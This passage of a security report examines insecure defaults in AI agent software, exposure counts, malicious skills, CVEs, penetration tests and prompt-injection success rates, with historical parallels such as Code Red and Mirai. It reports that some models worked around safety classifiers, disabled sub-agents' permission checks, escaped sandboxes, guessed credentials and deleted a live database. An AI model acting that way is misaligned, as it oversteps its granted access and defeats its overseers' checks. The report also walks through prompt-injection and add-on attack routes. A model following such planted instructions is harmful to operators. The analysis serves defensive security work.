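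By September, OpenClaw also allowed pairing over unencrypted connections, so the workaround was no longer needed. A related switch for turning off the device check had stopped working. The maintainers still recommend encryption because anyone who can watch unencrypted traffic can read the token.

### Why the counts run from 635 to half a million

Several companies scan the internet for OpenClaw instances. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) has one of the earliest counts. SecurityScorecard's February figures appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and the news site Claw Times reported two later figures, both from Censys data. Modat, Censys, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard all sell products or services for finding exposed systems, so a large count is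 good advertising for them.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What the scanners counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 635 | 26–28 January | Control pages that anyone could open | Modat |
| 21,639 | 31 January | Web pages with the Clawdbot or Moltbot title | Censys |
| Over 30,000 | 27 January–8 February | Different installations seen in daily scans of port 18789 | Cruz |
| 40,214, at 28,663 addresses | 9 February | Matches for the product's icons, certificates and domain names | Infosecurity Magazine |
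| Over 135,000 | By 12 February | SecurityScorecard's continuing scan | Constantinescu |
| About 500,000 | Late March | Results of a live search in Censys | Claw Times |
| 63,070 | 31 March | Hosts that answered and matched OpenClaw's fingerprint | CyberDesserts |

Part of the difference is real growth. Censys's count rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Cruz measured an increase of 177% between 27 and 28 January. Modat and Censys made their counts three days apart, so with growth this fast, both could be roughly right.

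The companies also counted different things. Cruz's total includes every installation that appeared on any of 13 days, including any later switched off, so fewer were online at any one time. SecurityScorecard's two figures come from the same scan, which found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses, about 1.4 per address. SiliconANGLE presented the larger number as later growth, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives over 40,000 for the first 24 hours of scanning.

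Each method also misses some installations or includes false matches. Cruz's daily scans covered only the default port, but Modat found control pages on a surprising variety of others. Censys searched for page titles with the project's two earlier names, so its January count would have left out pages already called OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard also searched certificates and domain names, which finds installations a title search would miss, but a domain name containing "openclaw" may belong to a fan site or a hosting company. Some matches, including one Modat found, were honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

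The two counts from late March are the hardest to reconcile, because both used Censys's data and one is nearly eight times the other. The larger comes from an interview at a security conference, where Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks ran a search and read out "almost half a million". He had seen 230,000 the week before. Claw Times does not give the search terms. For the smaller count, Censys probed the hosts and counted those that responded like OpenClaw. CyberDesserts describes the smaller count as a sharp fall from February's peak, and it is a much better figure for March than the larger one.

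The larger count has been repeated more widely. *ASTELD* (2026), an academic paper from August that proposes a way to classify agents, gives "approximately 500,000+" internet-facing installations without mentioning the lower count. It attributes the exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud hosting and deliberate choice by users, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

### Exposed, open, exploitable, attacked

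Most of the installations that Censys reached in January asked for a token, but none of the scans by Censys, Cruz or SecurityScorecard counted the OpenClaw gateways that anyone could use without a login. The share of such gateways is the most important number for this subject, but measuring it properly would mean trying to enter other people's systems. Cruz states that Bitsight tested only its own installation.

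SecurityScorecard estimated that attackers could take over 12,812 of the 40,214 installations, or 32%, by running their own commands. SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine also both gave a figure of 63%, which SiliconANGLE applied to "exploitable" installations and Infosecurity Magazine to "vulnerable" ones in general. The share on SecurityScorecard's own page is 35.4%. 12,812 would be 63% of the total only if there were about 20,300 installations. The percentages may differ because they were taken at different times, as SecurityScorecard updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes, or because they use different definitions of "vulnerable".

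SecurityScorecard presumably based its estimate on the version each installation was running, since testing for the flaws directly would have meant attacking the installations. An old version usually has the flaw, but exploiting it may require more than an open port. For example, one of the three flaws that SecurityScorecard cited requires the victim to click a link. The maintainers had fixed all three in version 2026.1.29, ten days before the report.

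*ASTELD* estimates that a little over 15,000 installations were directly exploitable in late March. This is only slightly more than SecurityScorecard's figure from seven weeks earlier, although the paper uses a total twelve times as large as SecurityScorecard's. If both estimates of exploitable installations are about right, the number of gateways in serious danger changed far less in those seven weeks than readers of the headlines would have thought.

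There is even less evidence of actual break-ins. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to "prior breach activity", which SiliconANGLE took to mean that some had already been compromised. It may only mean that an address appears in records of earlier breaches. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so the breach may have happened to another customer. Constantinescu's article, published three days after the report, mentions tens of thousands of installations with links to breached infrastructure or known malicious addresses. The increase seems more likely to come from a broader definition than from a wave of attacks. Jeremy Turner, who leads threat research at SecurityScorecard, spoke of exploitation as still to come, calling it "only a matter of time".

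Cruz quotes researchers who set up a honeypot on OpenClaw's port and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones ignored the model, connected to the gateway and tried to bypass its login, using requests that matched functions in OpenClaw's published code.

Modat also found that the gateway exposed information through multicast DNS, a system that helps devices on a local network find one another. Its announcements included the computer's name, folder paths and the port for remote login. Modat picked up these announcements from 1,487 hosts, of which only 88 had a control page that outsiders could open. OpenClaw's 30 January release cut the default announcement to a minimum. By September, the feature started automatically only on Macs.

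*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study from October, collected security complaints about OpenClaw from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues and sorted the 521 weaknesses they described. Poor access control accounted for 35.3%, more than twice the 16.7% for injection of all kinds, and exposure accounted for 18.4%. The access control group includes both network interfaces open to outsiders and overly broad permissions, so the share that concerns logins is unclear. One post could also count several times, and people who write about security on Reddit are hardly typical operators.

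### Products that shipped without a login

OpenClaw got most of the attention because it was popular, but its login default in February was stricter than that of several other agent products.

PraisonAI, an open-source toolkit for running groups of agents, included an older web server with authentication switched off in the code, so its access check approved everyone. Any visitor could list the configured agents and start the operator's workflow at the operator's expense. Visitors could not give the agents new instructions, because the server ignored the text of their messages and always ran the workflow as configured. The flaw affected versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and the maintainers fixed it in 4.6.34.

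GitHub published an advisory on 11 May 2026 at 13:56 UTC. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that a scanner requested the vulnerable page 3 hours and 44 minutes later. Clark works for Sysdig, a security company that runs decoy systems at several cloud providers to measure this delay. Eight minutes before that request, the same scanner had looked for common mistakes on any kind of website. On its second pass, it concentrated on agent software and MCP servers, sending more than one request a second.

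The scanner read the list of agents and left without starting a workflow. Clark interprets this as a first step, in which an attacker records which systems are open before returning with other tools. That is likely, but the visits to Sysdig's decoys do not show that anyone attacked a real PraisonAI user. The scanner's makers may also have had more than four hours to prepare. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2026) contains an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, dated 8 May. If the flaw was already public then, they had three days. Sysdig sells software that detects attacks as they happen, the kind of protection Clark recommends as the best answer to fast exploitation.

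GCVE classes the flaw as both a missing login and an insecure default, so this default received a CVE entry. OpenClaw's maintainers, by contrast, describe running commands without approval as intended behaviour. The reason for the difference may be that almost nobody would defend a public server that lets anyone start the operator's agents. PraisonAI's sample deployment file was worse than the code alone because it combined the missing login with the address 0.0.0.0, and the configuration it produced gave no warning. The project's newer server listens on loopback by default and supports an access key.

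Microsoft found a more serious case in Mage AI, an open-source program for building data and AI pipelines. Many companies run such programs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines, and install them from a chart, a package of ready-made settings. Mage AI's official chart gave the program a public internet address and no login. Anyone who opened the program's web page could run shell commands under an account with nearly full control of the whole group. Microsoft reported in May 2026 that attackers were exploiting such installations. After Microsoft contacted the project, Mage AI turned authentication on by default.

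Microsoft calls this an "exploitable misconfiguration", which it defines as a matter of users' configuration choices. The term does not fit Mage AI, because a user who followed the official instructions had made no such choice. It fits Microsoft's other two examples better. Kagent, which runs agents on Kubernetes, and AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's own tool for designing groups of agents, both came without a login, but neither was public until someone exposed it.

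Leaving out the login is reasonable if only the local machine can connect, but a single change removes all the protection. An operator who publishes a port to see AutoGen Studio from a second computer may not realise that only the address kept strangers out. OpenClaw's rule handles this better because the gateway checks for a login when the operator changes the address. Kagent and AutoGen Studio could adopt the same rule and still start without a password on a developer's laptop.

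### Model servers and MCP servers

The same problem affects software that agents depend on. *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, by Marr, an engineer at the security company Intruder, describes a scan for several such products at once. Intruder searched public certificate records for names that start with "ai" or "llm", or that refer to popular AI products, and found just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services.

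| Product | What it does | Found on the internet | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs language models on the operator's own machine | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | About 31% |
| Langflow | Builds agent workflows | Over 300 | 25 | About 8% |
| Flowise | Builds agent workflows | Over 2,650 | 92 | About 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page for language models | Over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

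For Ollama, Intruder sent "Hello" to each server that listed a model and counted the ones that replied. A reply is stronger evidence than a version number or a page title because it proves that a stranger can use the model. The true share could be higher, since a server that is overloaded or has a broken model may not reply. But Intruder's sample contains only servers with a recognisable name and a certificate, and the share among servers without a recognisable name could be quite different.

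Marr sees an upward trend because Cisco had found 18% of exposed servers open in the same way in September 2025. The two companies sampled servers differently, so the increase may not be real.

Intruder used the same method for all four products in the table, yet Ollama servers were open about 150 times as often as Open WebUI pages. Some of the gap may come from who uses each product and for what, but careless operators are unlikely to explain all of it. Marr's colleagues examined fresh installations of the products they had found open. They saw in the source code that authentication was off by default and that many projects put a new user straight into an administrator's account.

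An open Ollama server is usually less dangerous than an open agent, because a model without tools can only return text. The operator still pays for the computing strangers use. Intruder found 518 models on these servers that passed requests to well-known commercial models, so strangers could use those too. Flowise is closer to the cases above, since its workflows can contain stored credentials and tools that write files or run code. Intruder announced in the same post that its commercial scanner would soon detect these exposures.

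MCP servers have tools by definition. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026), a summary of a Censys post from May, reports 12,520 servers at 8,758 addresses that accepted connections without credentials. Microsoft's 15% figure for remote MCP servers came out the same month, but the two figures cannot be combined because Microsoft did not publish the total behind its percentage.

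Censys's count also includes an unknown number of harmless servers. For example, a company has no reason to require a login for an MCP server that searches its public manuals. Microsoft's figure is more worrying because it covers only servers that gave strangers access to sensitive data or operations.

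## How the defaults combine into a larger attack surface

The defaults control different parts of an attack. The listening address and the login determine who can send the agent instructions directly. The command policy determines what the agent may run, the sandbox determines what it can reach on the computer, and its credentials determine which accounts it can use elsewhere. An attacker usually has to get past several of these, so one strict setting can limit the damage even when several others are loose.

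Suppose the instruction planted in the invoice has led an OpenClaw installation with default settings to upload the folder of contracts. The agent then finds an SSH key in the home folder and uses it to log in to the company's web server. A sandbox would have hidden both the contracts and the key. If the key had not been on that laptop, the attacker would have got the contracts but not access to the server.

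Loose defaults also weaken protections that the operator has turned on. A narrow mailbox token offers little protection if the agent can read every other key in the home folder. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026) reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and noted that an agent without a sandbox can reach its own program files and settings. A planted instruction could therefore lead it to switch off its security features one by one, including approval prompts. The researchers call this a theoretical possibility and do not report having done it.

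### Four routes and four protections

The table covers cases where the operator has turned on only one protection. "Scoped credentials" means the agent has only the access its task needs and can't reach any other keys. "Stops" would mean the route could no longer cause serious harm.

| Route | Login | Approval | Sandbox | Scoped credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile message or page | Limits: strangers cannot message the agent directly, but it still reads their emails and web pages. | Limits: a person may notice a command unrelated to the task, or may click yes. | Limits: other folders are out of reach, but the agent can leak what it has to read for the task. | Limits: the agent can misuse only the access it has, for example by emailing the wrong person. |
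| Malicious add-on | Nothing: the operator installs the add-on, so it is already past the login. | Limits: the agent's commands can trigger prompts, but a plugin's own code does not. | Limits: it confines the agent's commands, but OpenClaw's plugins run outside it. | Limits: there are fewer keys to steal, but the add-on can use the ones that remain. |
| Software flaw | Limits: many flaws are usable only after logging in, but some bypass the login. | Nothing: an attacker who controls the program can run code without a prompt. | Limits: it can contain a flaw in a sandboxed tool, but not one in the gateway. | Limits: the attacker gains only the access those credentials give. |
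| The agent's own mistake | Nothing: the agent is working for its legitimate operator. | Limits: a person can catch a mistake that shows in the command, but may miss one inside a script. | Limits: other files are safe unless the agent finds a way out. | Limits: services refuse actions outside the agent's permissions, but not mistakes within them. |

No protection in the table is marked as stopping any of the four routes, which is the main reason for using several at once. The sandbox and scoped credentials limit all four because they work even when nobody has recognised the attack. The marks do not show how much each protection helps. On a public server, for instance, a login may matter more than all the other protections combined.

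Some attackers message the agent directly. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies from stress tests of agents, includes cases in which agents obeyed non-owners and gave them unauthorized access. A login or a list of approved senders would address some of these cases but would not stop an attacker who impersonates an approved person.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. OpenClaw's operators can download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked there (12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. These skills typically told the user to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and other data.

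A few days later, the security company Snyk published its ToxicSkills study, which covered 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace. Snyk found a security flaw in 1,467 skills (37%) and at least one critical problem in 534 (13%), but confirmed only 76 (2%) as malicious.

Koi's 12% and Snyk's 13% measure different things. Snyk's figure covers skills with a critical problem, which may only be a password left in by a careless author, so Koi's 341 malicious skills are better compared with Snyk's 76. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the ClawHavoc campaign. Koi counted every skill in it separately, and without them its total would be six. ClawHub may also have removed many of those skills before Snyk's scan, and Snyk included a second marketplace with skills that Koi never examined. Both companies counted the skills on offer, so their figures are little help in estimating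 how many people installed one.

The ClawHavoc skills show the limits of the table's add-on row. If the operator installs the extra program by hand, it runs outside the agent, so the agent's approval prompts and sandbox don't apply. If the agent installs it, both can help, but neither would be active under the later default of running every command without asking.

The only built-in defence that Eykholt and colleagues list for OpenClaw's skills is code analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Such a scan can recognise known malware in a file, but it is less suited to judging English text that asks the reader to download something. Plugins are trusted even more than skills. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), a July advisory about an unrelated flaw, notes that OpenClaw's security model treats installed plugins as trusted unless a separate policy restricts them.

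Checking an add-on before installation also can't account for later changes to it. Anthropic's engineers point out that an operator can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, whereas the owner of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the operator approves it. Even a non-malicious tool can deliver harmful text, as when a connector to a code-hosting site loads a project description that contains planted instructions.

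### CVE-2026-25253 and gateways on loopback

In OpenClaw's best-known flaw, the control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without asking the operator to confirm, and sent the operator's stored token. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a crafted link or malicious website could therefore send the token to an attacker, who could then connect to the operator's gateway and run commands. The flaw affected all versions before 2026.1.29 and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

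A gateway bound to loopback was still at risk. Loopback blocks only incoming connections, but here the operator's browser opened a connection to the attacker. The browser runs on the same machine as the gateway, so it is inside the trusted boundary. GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories describes a related flaw in the browser tools, where loopback reduced exposure but malicious websites could still send requests through the operator's browser. The internet scans for exposed gateways would have missed private laptops vulnerable in this way.

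According to GitLab's advisory, an attacker who had the token could also change the sandbox settings and the tool policies. An operator who had turned on the sandbox could therefore lose it in the same attack. On an installation with default settings, the sandbox would already have been off.

There is little evidence that attackers used the flaw widely. In an assessment dated 3 February, CISA reported that a proof of concept existed, the technical impact was total and attackers could not automate the exploit (GCVE, 2026). The last point is plausible, since somebody had to open the link or visit the site. But the assessment came only a few days after the fix, so it cannot show what happened later to people who never updated.

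Other flaws affected the protections themselves. GitLab lists a flaw in OpenClaw's Mac app where a confirmation window showed only the first 240 characters of a message but ran all of it, and another that let a program without approval rights approve waiting commands. A third allowed dangerous container options into the Docker sandbox, which could let a command escape. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest case, according to Anthropic, a command in the project's settings ran as soon as Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

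### Mistakes and workarounds without an attacker

Replit's agent deleted a live database without any outside influence, and newer models also sometimes exceed their permissions to finish a job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released in September, reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. In a few cases it started sub-agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and says the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. One person would rarely encounter this, but the rate still allows for nearly 100 cases per million completions.

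During external testing, one of Anthropic's partners also saw the model exploit a weakness to read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. Some training environments had accidentally rewarded an earlier stage of the model for guessing credentials, and the habit spread to other environments. Anthropic removed the environments that caused this from later training. Guessing is a particular problem for scoped credentials, which limit an agent's access only if it uses no credentials beyond those it was given.

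Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the successor released in November was less prone to escaping sandboxes in controlled tests.

### IBM's penetration tests

In May 2026, Eykholt and colleagues published the results of two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). They ran the tests in 2025 on unnamed proprietary products to see whether stricter development and review made commercial agents safer than open-source ones.

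One product was an assistant that finds and fixes bugs reported on GitHub. When a developer tags a bug report, the assistant copies the project, analyses the report and proposes a change. The testers acted as an outsider who could read the code and file reports but not change anything. They could hide instructions in a report that the assistant read but the developer could not see on the page. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, which let the testers influence the proposed fix.

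The testers also got their own code to run on the computers that hosted the assistant. The assistant's command tool accepted only programs on an approved list, but some of those had little-known features that could start other programs. From there, the testers could connect to an outside server and reach cloud storage with copies of other projects. Monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

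The other product let customers build chatbots with ready-made tools, including one that ran Python code. The code ran with almost no restrictions, because the developers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page also let the testers run code without involving the model.

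Eykholt and colleagues do not divide these findings into defaults and bugs, but most of them can be sorted from the descriptions.

| Finding | Product | Default or bug |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted programs could start forbidden ones | GitHub assistant | Bug in the command filter |
| A match on the permitted list skipped the check for forbidden commands | GitHub assistant | Bug in the command filter |
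| A developer's tag counted as approval for everything that followed | GitHub assistant | Default |
| Commands could reach stored copies of other projects | GitHub assistant | Default |
| Containers could connect to any outside address | Both | Default |
| Python code ran almost without restriction | Chatbot builder | Default |
| Certificates and internal addresses remained in the container | Chatbot builder | Probably a default |
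| Files from one session were still there in another | Chatbot builder | Unclear |

Testers got into the GitHub assistant through bugs, and its default settings determined what they could reach from there. Correcting the filter would have closed that entrance, but the next bug would have led to the same storage and open network. The testers needed no bug to get into the chatbot builder because it was built to run customers' code. The GitHub assistant's developers had defended their approval rule by saying that users who tag a report "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This is hard to accept when the page does not show those users the text the agent will act on.

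Two products are too few to say how common such weaknesses are, and the researchers give no success rates. They had access to the GitHub assistant's source code, although they say a determined attacker could have done the same without it. The products may have changed since 2025.

In their later review of OpenClaw, Eykholt and colleagues call CVE-2026-25253 a transient bug, but describe the danger of an agent that can rewrite its own settings as an "intrinsic byproduct" of its power to act as the user. "Intrinsic" is a little too strong, because the danger depends partly on the main session running without a sandbox, which the researchers themselves describe as a default. Codex's sandbox already prevents changes to its own configuration folder.

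### Do better models make wide access safe?

Models now follow planted instructions much less often, and some people conclude that wide access matters less as a result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If attacks almost never work, restricting the agent sacrifices a lot of convenience for very little extra safety.

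The newest figures partly support this. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of attacks that people devised in public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among models from other companies, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

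Results for the same model differ greatly between tests, however. Anthropic's system card gives these rates for Fable 5.1.

| Test | How the attacks were made | Attempts that succeeded | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | People wrote them for competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Controlling a browser | Testers developed them against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
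| Controlling a desktop | An automated attacker practised on the test tasks | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding | An automated attacker practised on the test tasks | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same, with longer and more varied practice | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The added safeguards check what the agent reads for planted instructions, and in the browser test a classifier also reviewed the agent's actions. Even with the safeguards on, the stronger coding attacker, given 200 attempts at each scenario, succeeded at least once in 36 of 40.

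Most of the weakness in the coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier passes some of Fable 5.1's requests. Those requests accounted for all the stronger attacker's successes in the test without added safeguards. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 resists injection well, but an operator's safety depends on the whole product, including the older model. OpenClaw's operators can also choose a cheaper model from another company.

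Anthropic calls the coding tests highly permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. Default settings weaken that argument, because anyone can install OpenClaw, leave the settings alone and practise on a copy that closely resembles thousands of others. Eykholt and colleagues noticed the same problem with the GitHub assistant, which attackers could test on their own projects before attacking a more valuable one.

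The rates also depend on how recent the attacks are. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported its rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. The September figure is more than twice as high, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and included answers from fallback models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on office work, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security and cites the attacks' success rate when it advertises the benchmark.

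### How a low rate adds up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

For example, if each malicious email had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who sent the invoice agent one a day for a year would have about a 31% chance of succeeding at least once.

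Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that has resisted an attack once will often resist it again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100, which is fairly close for a few attempts but far too high for many. Anthropic's engineers report a success rate against Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts, compared with the formula's 9.5%. The 31% for the invoice agent is therefore probably too high, but the true figure would still be well above 0.1%.

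An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. Anthropic's system card gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, where agents read it while summarising mail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker can expect one success per thousand inboxes. This average holds even if the attempts are not independent. But when many agents run the same model with the same defaults, their failures are likely to coincide, so most emails may compromise no agents while an occasional one compromises many.

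The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's access, and operators tend to give better models more access. If the success rate falls from 1% to 0.1% but the operator connects accounts worth ten times as much, the expected loss stays the same. In a May 2026 account, Anthropic's engineers wrote that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had become routine. They wrote that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage from each failure keeps growing.

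Much of the table would stay the same even if the model resisted every planted instruction. In the attack through CVE-2026-25253, the control page leaked the token without involving the model, and the attacker could then use the gateway with the operator's privileges. The model also plays no part when an operator installs a malicious program by hand.

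## Earlier software that shipped with insecure defaults, and what changed it

Software makers have reversed insecure defaults in Windows network services, connected devices, databases, cloud storage and Office macros, usually after large-scale attacks. These cases show how long a correction can take, how much it helps, and what happens to installations that never receive it.

### Windows services that people did not know they were running

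Around 2000, Microsoft shipped its server software with most features switched on. Windows 2000 Server installed a web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), by default, according to ServerWatch's *IIS 6.0 on Windows Server 2003*. Microsoft wanted people to find features easily, so it turned on many that a given user might never need (Directions on Microsoft, 2004). Some customers preferred this. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published, its chief security strategist, Scott Charney, recalled a chief information officer who wanted a setup wizard to turn everything on so as to minimise downtime.

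The harm became clear on 19 July 2001, when the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in IIS. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw at least three weeks earlier.

The number of infected machines rose sharply at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening. Public web servers normally run all night, so the researchers suspected that many of these machines were office computers whose users did not know they had a web server. Users who don't know about a web server have no reason to patch it. The researchers questioned the wisdom of "automatically enabling software unbeknownst to the end user".

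Moore and colleagues also measured how people responded to warnings by checking 10,000 of the infected addresses every day from 24 July. The press had widely reported that the worm would return on 1 August, but the number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5% a day in the last week of July. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. On 14 August it was about 66% in the United Kingdom but only 13% in China, and the researchers called for better communication of threats to countries where people don't speak English.

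The Slammer worm spread on 25 January 2003, about six months after a patch for the flaw it exploited became available. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Cash machines failed and airlines cancelled flights. Network administrators began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine it could reach.

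Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database and MSDE, a smaller version bundled with other products. Microsoft's *Application Center 2000 and the Slammer Worm* confirms that one of those products installed MSDE by default, so some operators probably had a database they had not chosen to install. But CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) says that not every program with MSDE listened to the network by default, and the worm could infect only those that did.

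### How Microsoft changed the Windows defaults

Microsoft had begun to change its approach to security in January 2002, a year before Slammer, when Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. He wrote that products should emphasise security "right out of the box" (eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face*). The Register was sceptical, because Microsoft had needed years of public embarrassment before it stopped Outlook from launching malicious programs automatically.

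The first large result was Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft released in April 2003. Its developers had turned off or reduced more than 30 settings, and the web server stayed off unless an administrator turned it on. Charney called this "a tremendous cultural change for us and our customers".

*Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) gives the engineering argument for the change. Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, wrote that software makers can't predict future flaws or rely on people to install patches, but attackers can't exploit a flaw in a feature that isn't running. To compare versions of Windows, Howard's group counted 17 kinds of exposure, such as open network ports and services with system rights, and weighted each by its danger.

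By this measure, Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half as much. Adding the web server raised the newer score only to 188.8. Turning on the firewall included in every copy of Windows XP, the version for desktop computers, cut its measured exposure by about a third, from 189.5 to 124.4. Howard warned that the scores do not measure code quality and are useful only for comparing similar products. The scores also come from Microsoft, and they make its own products look good.

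Windows XP went on sale three months after Code Red with its firewall off, and few people turned it on. Doing so meant running a wizard or searching through the network settings, which "proved too difficult for many users", according to Andersen and Abella (2004) in *Part 2*, a Microsoft guide to the later changes. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected more than 100,000 Windows computers in its first week. Andersen and Abella wrote that a firewall on by default would have greatly reduced the damage, whether or not people had installed the patch.

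Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on for every network connection. Microsoft accepted that the update would break some things. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) advised people to back up important data before installing it. Several remote management tools stopped working until an administrator opened a port.

The designers made exceptions narrow and fairly easy to grant. An administrator could add a program to a list, and Windows then opened the program's ports only while it was listening on them. Once someone enabled file sharing, it worked by default only with computers on the local network. If the firewall service failed to start, Windows still blocked all incoming connections, even though this also kept out an administrator trying to fix the problem remotely.

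### What the firewall changed, and who never got it

*The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Rains) gives infection rates for the first half of 2007, based on Microsoft's free malware removal tool. Windows Vista, the successor to XP, had 60% fewer infections than XP with Service Pack 2 and 91.5% fewer than XP with no service pack, so XP with Service Pack 2 had roughly a fifth as many infections as the original XP. A Microsoft executive had earlier claimed that XP with Service Pack 2 was 15 times less likely to be infected, as eWeek reported, which looks too high.

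The whole difference can't be attributed to the firewall, because Service Pack 2 also contained earlier security fixes and many other changes, and people who install updates probably take more care in general. The figures for Blaster are more relevant, since that worm arrived over the network. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that Microsoft's tool was still removing 500 to 800 copies a day, almost none of them from computers with Service Pack 2. But those computers also had the patch for Blaster, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having the firewall on by default.

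The update reached people slowly. By July 2005, Microsoft had distributed 218 million copies, equal to about 59% of all XP installations, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (2005). The true share was probably higher, because a company could install one copy on many machines. More than a year after the release, the executive whom eWeek quoted put the share at just under 70% worldwide but only around 50% in Spain and South Korea.

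A Microsoft manager told Naraine that many of the daily Blaster removals were reinfections, because people had reinstalled Windows from the original disc, which restored the flaw. Another manager called the computers that nobody would ever update "eternal carriers" for the worm. A year after the Slammer outbreak, eWeek's *Locking Down SQL Server 2000* described a test in which an unpatched server was connected to the internet several times and the worm infected it in under ten minutes. According to eWeek's *Microsoft's Security Report Finds Enterprises Vulnerable to Worms*, XP with Service Pack 1, by then seven years old, still had the highest infection rate of any Windows version in the second half of 2009, at 21.7 computers cleaned per 1,000 runs of the removal tool, compared with 1.4 for the best versions.

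### Factory passwords and Mirai

Makers of cameras, video recorders and home routers commonly gave every unit of a model the same username and password. This was cheap because the factory could load identical software onto each device and print the same manual for all of them. Anyone could look up the password, which simplified support but also gave attackers access.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, examines what followed. A botnet is a group of infected devices that an attacker controls together. Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, searched the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried ten username and password pairs on each, drawn at random from a list of 62. If only one pair on the list worked on a device, the chance of success was about 16% after one visit and about 83% after ten. Infected devices searched constantly for others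 to infect.

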